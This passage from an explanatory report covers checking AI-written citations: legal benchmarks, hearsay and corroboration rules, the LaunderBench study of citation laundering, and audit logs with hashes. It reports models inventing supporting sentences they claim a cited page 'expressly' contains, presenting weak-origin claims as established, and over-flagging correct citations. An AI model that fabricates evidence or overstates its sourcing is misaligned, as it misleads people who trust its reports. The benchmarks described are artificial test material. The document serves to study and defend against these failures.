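For GPT-5 as an agent, the F1 score is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55, which matches the 55.0% that Liu and colleagues report. It is far below the recall of 84.4% because about six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms.

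Outside the benchmark, the share of false alarms would be higher. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong (1,107 of 4,499, or 24.6%), because Liu and colleagues wanted a balanced test. With fewer errors to find, a checker gives fewer correct warnings, but it still raises false alarms about the correct citations:

precision = (s × recall) / (s × recall + (1 − s) × w)

Here s is the share of citations that are wrong, and w is the number of false warnings per correct citation. The published figures give a rough value for w. Out of 1,000 citations from the benchmark, about 246 are wrong, and GPT-5 finds 208 of them. Its precision is 40.8%, so those 208 correct warnings come with about 301 false ones, or 0.40 for each of the 754 correct citations. The same calculation gives w = 0.064 for Claude Code.

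| Share of citations that are wrong | Precision of GPT-5 as an agent | Precision of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

The middle row is fairly close to an unedited AI draft, since GPT-5.1 fabricates 6.57% of its citations, not counting other errors. If 50 out of 1,000 citations are wrong, GPT-5 finds 42 of them but also gives about 380 false warnings. Someone who checked 422 random citations against the cases would find about 21 errors, so GPT-5 does only about twice as well as chance. Claude Code finds 31 of the 50, with about 61 false warnings.

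Which agent is better depends on who is checking. A lawyer filing a brief might put up with GPT-5's false alarms to catch 11 more errors, since one invented case can lead to a penalty. A court clerk who screens filings from hundreds of people can't follow up 380 false warnings per 1,000 citations, and might soon start ignoring all warnings. These estimates assume that both agents would raise false alarms about ordinary filings as often as in the test, which may not be true. But any checker that sometimes flags correct citations would have lower precision in the rows with fewer errors.

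### Paywalls and missing page numbers

Many of the agents' mistakes come from sources they couldn't open. US court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and according to Liu and colleagues, commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query. Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs Liu's team downloaded, 2,854 returned nothing in CourtListener. Most of these used numbers assigned by Westlaw or its competitor Lexis.

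The test included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code 11%. Gemini often seems to have treated a missing record as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 tended to keep looking. When it couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case with the same number, and accepted the citation. It was right, but a citation in another document is weaker evidence than the decision itself. Fabricated cases have already appeared in at least one judge's order, and a search might find that order too. Claude Code looked for the text of the decision instead. Finding the text shows that the case is real but doesn't verify its Westlaw number.

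Page numbers are the hardest part of a citation to check for free. The official ones come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies often lack them. About 20% of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In one excerpt, GPT-5 found two quoted phrases in the Supreme Court case *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but its copy had no page markers, so it marked the page number as pending rather than wrong.

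"Pending" was the right result there, and any citation checker needs one like it. A tool that can only return "correct" or "false" has to guess when a source is behind a paywall, and the reader can't tell which results are guesses.

People who represent themselves have the least access and, as Liu and colleagues point out, are among the most likely to rely on AI for drafting. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal reasonably said that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But the database helps people more than software, because, as Liu and colleagues note in their blog post, CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

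### Missing support is harder to notice than contradiction

Better access would fix only some of these errors. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of the cited decision and asked only whether it supported a claim. Their benchmark, PARCEL, is modeled on the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain why the case matters, for example that the court upheld bail because the defendant had threatened police officers.

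A model wrote up to ten accurate notes about each of 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, using notes from real briefs as examples. These 849 claims were labeled "Supported". The model then distorted them in two ways, which brought the total to 3,396 claims.

| Label | Claims | How the model produced them |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 849 | It wrote accurate notes about the decision |
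| Refuted | 1,698 | It reversed the outcome, swapped a name, removed a condition, or credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge (or the reverse) |
| Not Found | 849 | It added a plausible precedent, argument or detail that the decision never mentions |

Seven models then labelled every claim. Their accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, and all but one reached at least 0.90. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, but it apparently also wrote the claims, which may have given it an advantage.

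Across all seven models, 4.3% of refuted claims were wrongly accepted as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims with no support. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, accepted 4.4% of refuted claims and 48.8% of claims with no support. Half of the claims in PARCEL are refuted, which raises the overall accuracy because refuted claims are easier to detect.

The gap is probably due in part to how much text a model has to search. A single sentence that says "reversed" is enough to refute the claim "the court affirmed", but a model has to check the whole decision to establish that it never mentions something. Average accuracy was lowest, at 0.72, when the added material was a precedent that the decision doesn't cite.

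Another reason is that models fill gaps with information from their training. One unsupported claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never uses those words and gives only the section number of the New York traffic law that the driver violated. Models that recognised the section often marked the claim as supported.

That label is debatable. The description of the offence is accurate, and a New York lawyer might say the decision supports it. But a reader who opens the decision won't find the description there and will need a second source to learn what the section covers. If a model fills in that information without flagging it, the reader is relying on the model's memory while believing that the support comes from the court.

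Demir and Canbaz suggest having several models vote, because all seven they tested misjudged only eight of the same claims. But voting may help less than this suggests, because at least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims. A majority vote would have been right on about 95% of claims, slightly below the 97% that the best model reached alone. Disagreement between models may be more useful for choosing which claims a person should read.

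### The right case but the wrong page

Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, also reports as his main finding that models tend to accept related text as support. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, and treated the originals as correct. He then made false versions, some by substituting a different case and others by changing only the page number within the same case. He gave each model the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited source, or only the cited page if the citation named one. He then asked the model whether the source supported the point, and why.

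Fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When a citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Every model received the text of the page, so paywalls can't explain this result.

In one test, a short summary of a legal rule about reading statements in context cited page 364 of a case on Donald Trump's casino bonds. Verma changed the number to 371, a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that it said was on the page but wasn't. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" made the point. A lawyer who reads such an explanation without opening the page would become more confident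 in a wrong citation.

Verma then tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. The models caught more errors but also rejected more good citations. For briefs, GPT-5 caught 91% of wrong pages, up from 77%, but it also flagged 22.5% of valid citations, up from 14.4%. In a set of 1,000 citations with 50 wrong pages, GPT-5 would catch 7 more errors with the stricter prompt and raise about 77 more false alarms, or 11 for each additional error caught.

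The error rates are somewhat uncertain. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the altered pages may support the point by chance, and some of the original citations may have been poor, so a few of the models' apparent mistakes could be correct answers. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. But the gap between the error rates for wrong cases and wrong pages is too large for disputed labels to explain.

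When GPT-5 missed a wrong page in a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have detected. The search has to allow for omitted words, spelling differences and brackets, such as the "[t]he" that lawyers often write when they change a capital letter. Unlike a model, a search can't invent a sentence, so it seems sensible to use one for the fourth check and a model only for the fifth. The model should have to copy out the passage it relies on, so that the same search can confirm that the passage exists.

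### Checking the pump figure

In the invented pump example, the assistant wrote that "Model K pumps failed in 3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses". Suppose one of the three web pages it cites reproduces the hospital memo in full. The page opens, and its title and address match the citation. It has no page numbers and the assistant didn't quote anything, but a search for "3.1%" finds the figure in the memo. Someone in a hurry might approve the claim without checking further.

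For the fifth check, it helps to divide the sentence into parts and look for each one.

| Part of the claim | What the memo contains |
|---|---|
| Model K pumps | The same model |
| failed | Failures, though the checker should see how the hospital defined them |
| in 3.1% | 31 out of 1,000, which is 3.1% |
| of 1,200 recorded uses | 1,000 recorded uses |

The last row shows that the denominator is wrong. A model that judges support by topic could easily miss this, because the pump, the failures and the percentage all match. The error would be even easier to miss if the cited page gave the percentage without the number of uses. The figure of 1,200 would then be unsupported but not contradicted, and the models in PARCEL overlooked that kind of error more often.

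The wording of the request therefore matters. A model can answer "Does this page support the claim?" with a confident yes. If the user instead asks it to copy out the sentence that gives the number of uses, it has to return the sentence containing "1,000", return nothing, or invent a sentence that a text search won't find.

With the number corrected, the claim passes every check that applies to it. It could still be false even though the memo is authentic, because staff may have forgotten to record some of the failures.

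## Tracing repeated claims back to their origin

A page can support a claim exactly without showing how its author learned it. The author may have copied a second page, whose author copied a third. Each retelling can introduce a mistake, and several retellings can look like separate sources. Courts have a rule for chains of statements and ideas about corroboration, which is support from a source that doesn't depend on the first.

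### Hearsay within hearsay

Under Rule 805, the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a statement that contains another if each fits a hearsay exception. The drafters' notes from the U.S. Government Publishing Office give the example of a hospital record that includes a patient's age, as reported by his wife. The business records exception covers the entry but not what the wife said, because she wasn't giving the information as part of the hospital's routine work. Her statement needs its own exception, such as the one for statements made for diagnosis or treatment. The comment in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* similarly counts a nurse's note of a patient's words as two statements by two declarants.

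In the 1924 Illinois case *Daily v. Grand Lodge*, one link lacked a justification. The court accepted a church record as proof of a child's baptism and its date, but not of the child's age, beyond the fact that the child had been born by then. The church knew about the baptism first-hand but had presumably heard the age from the family. The same document can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The drafters of the federal rules later dropped this restriction for religious records because they thought people were unlikely to give false information at events like baptisms.

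Under Rule 805, courts test each link in a hearsay chain separately, which can make a long chain look more reliable than it is. Suppose each of five retellings has a 90% chance of preserving the claim, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five preserve it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A reader who can open the original should rely on it, even if every later page looks respectable.

### Ten people who heard one witness

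If ten people repeat what one witness told them, still only one person saw anything. Courts apply the same idea to a witness who repeats himself. In *Regina v Coll* (1889), Judge Holmes wrote that a party can't corroborate a witness by proving he said the same thing before. The current federal rules do let a party use an earlier statement to answer a charge that the witness recently made the story up. The statement can show that the witness told the story before the supposed motive for lying arose, but it doesn't add a second observer.

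Two real observers may not be independent either. The House of Lords' *R v H* (1995) describes a trial in which two girls accused the same man. The trial judge told the jury that one girl's evidence could support the other's only if the jury was sure the girls hadn't made up the story together.

A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone reports on it. A source confirms it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

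odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false)

One confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A second independent source multiplies them by 4 again. But someone who copies the first source confirms the claim whether it is true or false, so the copy multiplies the odds by 1 / 1 = 1.

| Reports that confirm the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
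|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source and one copy | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source and nine copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two sources, the second of which copies the first half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The case in the fourth row is probably common on the web, where some authors check a figure before repeating it. An author who checks the figure adds some support for it, but readers usually can't tell which authors checked.

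The law accepts general agreement as evidence on a few subjects, such as family relationships and the boundaries of land. The reason quoted in the drafters' notes is that people with personal knowledge have probably told others what they know, and the community has discussed it. That seems a sensible test for a claim described as "widely documented". The date of a famous battle is much more likely to meet it than the failure rate of one model of pump, which perhaps only a handful of people have ever measured.

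### Invented facts with one weak origin

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether language models notice that several pages share an origin. They were looking for citation laundering, which means presenting pages that depend on one weak origin as if they were independent support.

*LaunderBench* defines testimony as a report from a source that directly established the fact, and hearsay as a report that passed through at least one person who didn't. In law, if an eyewitness tells a friend what happened and the friend repeats it in court, the friend's statement is hearsay. But in *LaunderBench* the friend holds testimony, and only people further along the chain hold hearsay.

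The benchmark also has a rule for how strongly a model may word its answer. The pump examples here are invented.

| What the model has | What it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or verified evidence | State the claim | "The pump failed 31 times." |
| A first-hand report | Attribute the claim | "The hospital reports 31 failures." |
| A relayed or unverified report | Hedge | "The pump may have failed 31 times, but I can't confirm this." |
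| Its own inference | Mark it as an inference | "If later uses were similar, the rate is about 3%." |

Jiao and colleagues describe this as a cautious convention for the test, not a general theory of knowledge. Under this convention, independence isn't enough, because two people can guess independently.

One of their scenarios concerns the melting point of Karneth bronze, a fictional alloy. Four authoritative-looking pages give it as 924 °C, and all four cite the same blog post, by someone who melts scrap in a garage furnace, never got a clean thermometer reading and admits to having no data. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established because it was "widely documented across multiple sources".

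The main test has 100 such scenarios across 20 subject areas, and each scenario has five pages. The pages form a chain, all point to one page, or form two chains that look separate but end at the same origin. The origins are forum guesses, personal hunches, unsourced wiki edits, low-quality articles written for search engines, and fiction or satire that others took seriously. Claude Opus wrote the scenarios, and GPT-5.5 had to confirm that it didn't recognise the claims. The checks rejected about 40% of the first drafts.

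Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. In the bronze example, those records are a laboratory's heat measurements and an entry in an alloy registry. The controls are important because a model that doubted everything would get a perfect score on the weak-origin scenarios.

Jiao and colleagues gave the pages to twelve models and asked them to answer the question and state how well established the answer was.

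| Model | Weak-origin claims presented as established | Well-supported claims presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
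| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

Seven models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak-origin claims, and five laundered at most 5%. In a third version of the scenarios, one page carried an editor's note saying the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. No model then presented more than 4% of the claims as established. The models could therefore act on a warning, but without one, many didn't work out that the figure was poorly supported. Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the laundered answers explicitly cited agreement between sources.

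GPT-4.1-mini, one of the tested models, judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. As a check, five volunteers labelled a sample of answers without knowing which model had written each one. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4.1-mini's on all 72 answers that both had judged.

The percentages depend more on who wrote the scenarios. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new ones, the average laundering rate of the five OpenAI and Google models that had laundered most fell from 67% to 31% on o3's set and 39% on Gemini's. The ten commercial models still split into the same two groups, but the two open Qwen models were inconsistent. Qwen2.5-32B laundered 70 of the original 100 claims but only 2 of the 30 that o3 wrote. A figure like 72% for GPT-4o therefore doesn't estimate how often it would launder claims in ordinary use.

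### When only the citation links change

A model could do well on the main test without following any links, because the bronze blogger admits to guessing. A model that noticed this could doubt the figure without working out that the other four pages depended on the blog.

Jiao and colleagues therefore made 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style, like an entry in a register, and none contained an admission of guessing. The two scenarios in each pair differed only in two citation links. In one scenario all the links led back to a single page, and in the other they led back to two independent pages.

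| Model | One shared origin: presented as established | Two independent origins: presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 75% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded sharply to the links. The rates for the seven models not in this table changed by at most 11 points, and some didn't change at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the shared origin in 84 of 100 cases when asked, but its answers called the claim established in 98.

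The result for Haiku and Sonnet is the most surprising, since they laundered almost nothing in the main test. They were evidently cautious there because of how the origin was worded. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote the neutral origin pages as notes whose author called the claim a personal guess, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established, whether there was one guess or two.

Some answers in the middle column may be reasonable, because a dated register entry could be a decent source and some people would consider a claim established from one such entry. The change between the two columns is better evidence than either column alone. By that measure, Opus was sensitive to the links. It was also very cautious, accepting only half of the claims with two independent origins.

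This is a serious problem for anyone using the less sensitive models, because weak sources are rarely marked as weak. A guess on a company's website may look just like a measurement. Jiao and colleagues collected the models' answers in June and July 2026, so newer models may do better. One sign of this is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested separately from the twelve, presented 18% of the claims with a shared origin as established, compared with 99% of those with two origins.

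### Passing a verdict to another model

In a system with several models, one model may read the pages and another write the answer, so the second depends on what the first passes on. Jiao and colleagues tried this with four OpenAI models. Each model read the pages, wrote a short briefing, and then answered from the briefing without seeing the pages again. Each model also filled in a label stating where the claim came from.

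| Model | Weak origins it labelled correctly | Laundered, from its briefing alone | Laundered, from its briefing and its own label | Laundered, with Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

When GPT-4o had to fill in a label, it could almost always tell a weak origin from a strong one. Yet in 76 of the 100 answers it wrote from its own briefing, it called the claim established. With the label attached, it did so in only 3, which were the three cases it had labelled wrongly. GPT-4o could judge the origin, but its summary usually left that judgement out. Something similar may happen in systems such as Nvidia's AI-Q, which pass summaries from one stage to the next.

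With Opus's label, the four models laundered none of the 400 weak-origin claims and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field. When Opus instead wrote its own warning in prose, the models still laundered nothing but accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported claims, because the warning sometimes added doubts that the label didn't contain.

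The second model, however, follows the label and can't check it. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the labels, and it marked 41 of the weak origins as independent sources. The four models then presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers with a wrong label, and in none of the 236 with a correct one. A label makes the final answer more predictable, but someone still has to test the model that assigns it.

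That test needs both weak and well-supported claims. Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly labelled all 100 weak origins but only 1 of the 96 well-supported claims, because it labelled nearly everything weak. GPT-5-mini, a fairly cheap model, got every label right in both groups, so the first model doesn't have to be expensive.

A shorter experiment suggests that giving a model more information and leaving it to draw the right conclusion, the usual alternative, can fail. GPT-4o-mini still laundered the claim in 22 of 30 scenarios when it received a complete list of which page cited which. It laundered none when it received the verdict that the claim had a weak origin.

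### Repetition, another messenger and another observer

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated repetition from corroboration by writing 500 fictional situations in which a model has to choose between two answers, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Observers make records, and messengers pass them on without adding anything. The researchers changed one feature at a time and measured how far the choices of 13 models shifted.

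The comparison started with one messenger relaying one record. Next, the same messenger relayed it twice. Then a second messenger relayed the same record. Finally, the second messenger instead relayed a separate record by another observer, so there were still two messages from two messengers. The results are the shifts at each step, in percentage points, for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled situations. Negative figures are shifts in the opposite direction.

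| Model | Same messenger repeats the record | Second messenger relays the same record | Second messenger relays a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |

A separate record had the largest effect on every model in the table, as it should. Repetition alone also had a noticeable effect on Claude Opus 4.7, even though sending a record twice doesn't make it more likely to be right.

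The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems more encouraging than that of *LaunderBench*, where nine of the twelve models hardly reacted to the links. Zhang and colleagues had the models choose between two answers and stated in the text which record each message came from. Jiao and colleagues looked at how confidently a model worded an answer that no page disputed. A model could prefer the better-supported of two answers and still call an uncontradicted claim "well established". The effect of separate records also varied with the setup. For GPT-6 Sol, it was 42.3 points here but 0.7 points in another part of the study that varied the observers' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence at the same time.

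Both studies found that recognising something relevant doesn't mean using it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, one observer had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records didn't change its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified and followed the better observer every time.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve three Qwen models by changing their instructions. Restating the relevant facts in a paragraph before the question made all three respond less to a separate record. Listing the facts by source and adding a rule worked better. The rule included an instruction not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent. Adding the rule to the list raised the effect of a separate record from 36 to 58 points in the smallest model and by about 19 points in each of the other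 two.

Most of these questions had no correct answer, and nobody has established how many points a second observer should add in these stories, so a bigger shift isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, the rule takes only a few sentences, and it seems worth trying in any system that combines several sources.

### When the origin is missing

Both studies used made-up texts that show where each report came from. Web pages often give no source, and a search may find the copies but miss the original. In a small test with 30 scenarios, Jiao and colleagues removed the original source and left only copies that stated the claim confidently. GPT-4o-mini presented 23 of the claims as established, and Claude Haiku presented 5 that way. When every page kept the original warning that the claim was uncertain, neither model presented any of the claims as established.

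They also collected 20 real cases of copied errors, including the story that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. Given only pages that repeated the error, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established, and Claude Opus presented 1. Adding a page that exposed the problem reduced these counts to 1 and 0. For 10 cases, the researchers instead added the old, unsourced version of the Wikipedia article in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented 7 of those 10 claims as established, apparently because it counted the original article as another source that agreed.

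In six of those ten cases, the Wikipedia article made a claim without a source and later cited pages that had since repeated it. Someone who followed the article's references would have found support that ultimately came from the article itself. Dates can expose this circularity, because the first version of the claim is older than every page that now supports it.

The cases illustrate what tracing requires when a page has no links. Quotations, similar wording and publication dates can all suggest who copied whom, but any of them can mislead. With only twenty hand-picked cases, we can't tell how common citation laundering is. Opus may also have had an unfair advantage, since in at least three cases it remembered that the story was false.

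### Tracing the pump figure to its memo

In the invented example, the assistant cites three pages for the claim that "Model K pumps failed in 3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses". Suppose the first page, on a patient safety website, reproduces the hospital memo. The second is a trade newsletter that links to the safety website but gives 1,200 uses instead of 1,000. The third is a buyer's guide that cites no source.

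The newsletter links directly to the memo. The buyer's guide is harder to trace, but it appeared a month after the newsletter and repeats its mistaken figure of 1,200 uses. Two authors who read the memo separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the guide's author probably copied the newsletter. A shared error is often better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because people can get a fact right independently.

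The matching percentages should also have raised suspicion. Suppose a second hospital had pumps with the same underlying failure rate and counted 1,000 uses of its own. It would record exactly 31 failures only about 7% of the time, because chance would usually make the number a little higher or lower. The same 3.1% on three pages therefore looks more like one count repeated than three separate counts.

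Following Rule 805, a checker can then ask what justifies each link.

| Link | What to ask |
|---|---|
| From the pump to the hospital's log | Did staff see the failures and record them at the time? |
| From the log to the memo | Did the writer count every use and every failure? |
| From the memo to the safety website | Is the copy complete, and can the hospital confirm it? |
| From the website to the newsletter | Where did 1,200 come from? |
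| From the newsletter to the buyer's guide | Did the author check anything before repeating it? |

The fourth link fails because the newsletter's number doesn't match its source. The checker can drop the last two pages without losing any evidence, since neither author counted any pumps. If the first three links are sound, the assistant could write that one hospital recorded 31 failures in 1,000 uses and that it found no independent count.

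If the assistant passes this result to another model, the result needs a suitable label. The original labels in *LaunderBench* were independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting and unknown. None of them fits a genuine hospital memo that other pages repeat. Jiao and colleagues noticed this gap and added the number of independent sources to the record. In this case, that number is one.

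To raise that number, someone would have to find a count made by people who didn't use the memo. If another hospital reported 28 failures in 1,000 uses, its rate would differ slightly from 3.1%, but it would support a failure rate of around 3% much better than ten more pages repeating 3.1%.

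## Keeping a record that an outsider can check

The checker could trace the pump figure because all three pages were still online. If the newsletter's editor had since corrected 1,200 to 1,000, the checker might have blamed the assistant for a mistake it copied from the newsletter. To settle such questions later, someone has to save the relevant material when the assistant answers, and an outsider needs some reason to believe that nobody has changed it since. Police have a similar problem with physical evidence.

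### From the police car to the laboratory

In 2001, Boston police drove three suspects to the station, then searched the police car and found 19 small plastic bags hidden in a partition. Analysts at a state laboratory swore in certificates that the bags contained cocaine. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't use the certificates unless the analysts testified in person.

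The analysts knew what was in the bags they tested, but they hadn't been in the police car. Other evidence had to connect the two sets of bags. This is the purpose of a chain of custody, the documented sequence of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. For a bag of powder, it usually works like this:

1. The officer who finds the bag gives it a unique number and notes the place and time.
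2. The officer seals it in a container that nobody can open without leaving a visible trace.
3. Everyone who receives the bag or hands it on signs a log. An analyst who opens it writes down how much powder they removed and seals it again.
4. If an entry is missing, someone finds out where the bag was at the time and checks the seal.

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tells investigators of digital evidence to record every step from copying the disk to the final analysis. Each piece of evidence also needs an identifier precise enough to pick out one row among thousands. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, build each identifier from the device, the file, the table and the row, so "788492af_messages_42" is row 42 of the messages table in one phone's WhatsApp database.

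Few chains of custody are perfect. The dissenting judges in *Melendez-Diaz* feared that everyone who had touched the evidence would now have to testify. The majority replied in its first footnote that prosecutors may decide which steps are crucial enough to prove. It added, quoting an earlier appeals decision, that gaps "normally go to the weight of the evidence", which means the jury still sees the item but may trust it less.

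This follows from the low standard for authentication. A jury can still reasonably conclude that the bag is the same one if a signature is missing for one hour in a locked storeroom, but perhaps not if the seal is broken and a weekend is unexplained. The defendant can point out the gap either way. In a different drug case, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the defendant argued that prosecutors hadn't shown that the laboratory tested the same drugs an undercover agent had bought from him.

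If an AI system's log is missing an entry, such as who reviewed a claim, a reader could likewise trust the claim a little less without discarding it. But this only works if the reader can see that the entry is missing.

### How a hash seals a file

The digital counterpart of a seal is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters, whatever the file's size. A tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. If a checker gets the same hash for the hospital memo in March and in June, the file hasn't changed.

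The first part of Khatiwala and colleagues' identifier is a shortened hash of the device and the file's location. The hash doesn't include the message, so editing the message wouldn't change the identifier.

For a log, the software can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated partly from the hash before it. If someone changes the third entry in a log of 100, its hash changes and so do the 97 after it. But whoever keeps the log can recalculate all 98, so the chain protects against tampering by its keeper only if an outsider, such as a public timestamping service, holds a copy of a recent hash.

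Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026), in *CUSTOS*, describe a system for preserving evidence of computer break-ins that relies on this kind of separation. They assume that administrators and investigators, who may have wide powers over the monitored network, don't control the evidence store or its signing key. The system signs everything recorded so far at intervals, so an entry made just after one signature has no protection until the next. Srinivasan and Paramadilok also state that the signatures detect changes to a record but don't establish that its contents are true.

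### What a certificate proves

Two American rules let a party authenticate electronic records with a written certificate, which saves the expense of bringing a technician to court. Under both rules, the party must notify the other side in advance.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. According to JD Supra, the copy must have the same hash as the original. A certificate that the hashes match is good evidence that the copy is exact, but an exact copy also includes any lie in the original.

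As published on the Colorado Judicial Branch's website, Rule 902(13) covers a record from an electronic process "that produces an accurate result". LexBlog gives the example of a computer's record that someone plugged in a USB drive. A certificate for that record would have to describe how the operating system records such connections, why the result is accurate and how the printout reflects what the computer stored. Joseph writes in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate follows the same procedure as one for business records, but the party offering the item doesn't have to show that it is a business record.

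For a chatbot, it matters which process the technician certifies. A technician could honestly certify that the logging software accurately records whatever the assistant writes. That certificate would help to prove that the assistant wrote "3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses" on a particular afternoon, but not that the figure is true of the pumps. To certify that the assistant itself produces accurate results, the technician would need the kind of test results that the proposed Rule 707 calls for.

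### A record for one claim

Most AI systems that keep logs organise them by conversation or by action. Someone who doubts one sentence then has to search the whole log for whatever led to it. Keeping a record for each claim avoids this. The record should contain at least the claim's exact wording, the model version, the prompt, the passages the system retrieved, the time, any later edits and the reviewer's name.

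Here is such a record for the invented pump claim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Model K pumps failed in 3.1% of 1,200 recorded uses", second sentence of the answer |
| Model and software | Pump assistant 2.4, with the model version of 3 March and the search tool's settings |
| Prompt | "How reliable is the Model K pump?", plus the assistant's standing instructions |
| Time | 9 March, 14:02 |
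| Passage 1 | Patient safety website, copy of the hospital memo: 31 failures in 1,000 uses |
| Passage 2 | Trade newsletter: 3.1% of 1,200 uses, with a link to the website |
| Passage 3 | Buyer's guide: 3.1% of 1,200 uses, no source |
| Saved copies | All three pages as the assistant received them, with a hash of each |
| Independent counts found | One |
| Later edits | 10 March, 09:15: the reviewer changed the claim to "One hospital recorded 31 failures in 1,000 uses" |
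| Reviewer | Name, and what the reviewer opened: the copy of the memo, but not the hospital's own log |

The saved copies are probably the most useful entry, because they let a checker see within a minute that 1,200 came from the newsletter. A web address leads only to whatever is on the page today, and a hash would show that the page had changed since March but couldn't be used to recover the old text.

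The last entry matters because "reviewed" can mean anything from correcting a comma to telephoning the hospital. The record should also keep the original wording next to the edit, so that an outsider can tell whether the assistant or the reviewer made a mistake.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a more formal record structure for AI agents that write research reports. Each source has an entry with its address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Each reasoning step has an entry with the type of inference and the model that made it, and each claim has an entry with its wording and place in the report. Links between entries show, for example, whether a source supports or contradicts a claim. Their standard, Auditable Autonomous Research, has four measures for such a record. The last column applies them to the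 assistant's pump claim as it stood before the reviewer corrected it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Pump claim |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims | 1/1 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 2/3 |
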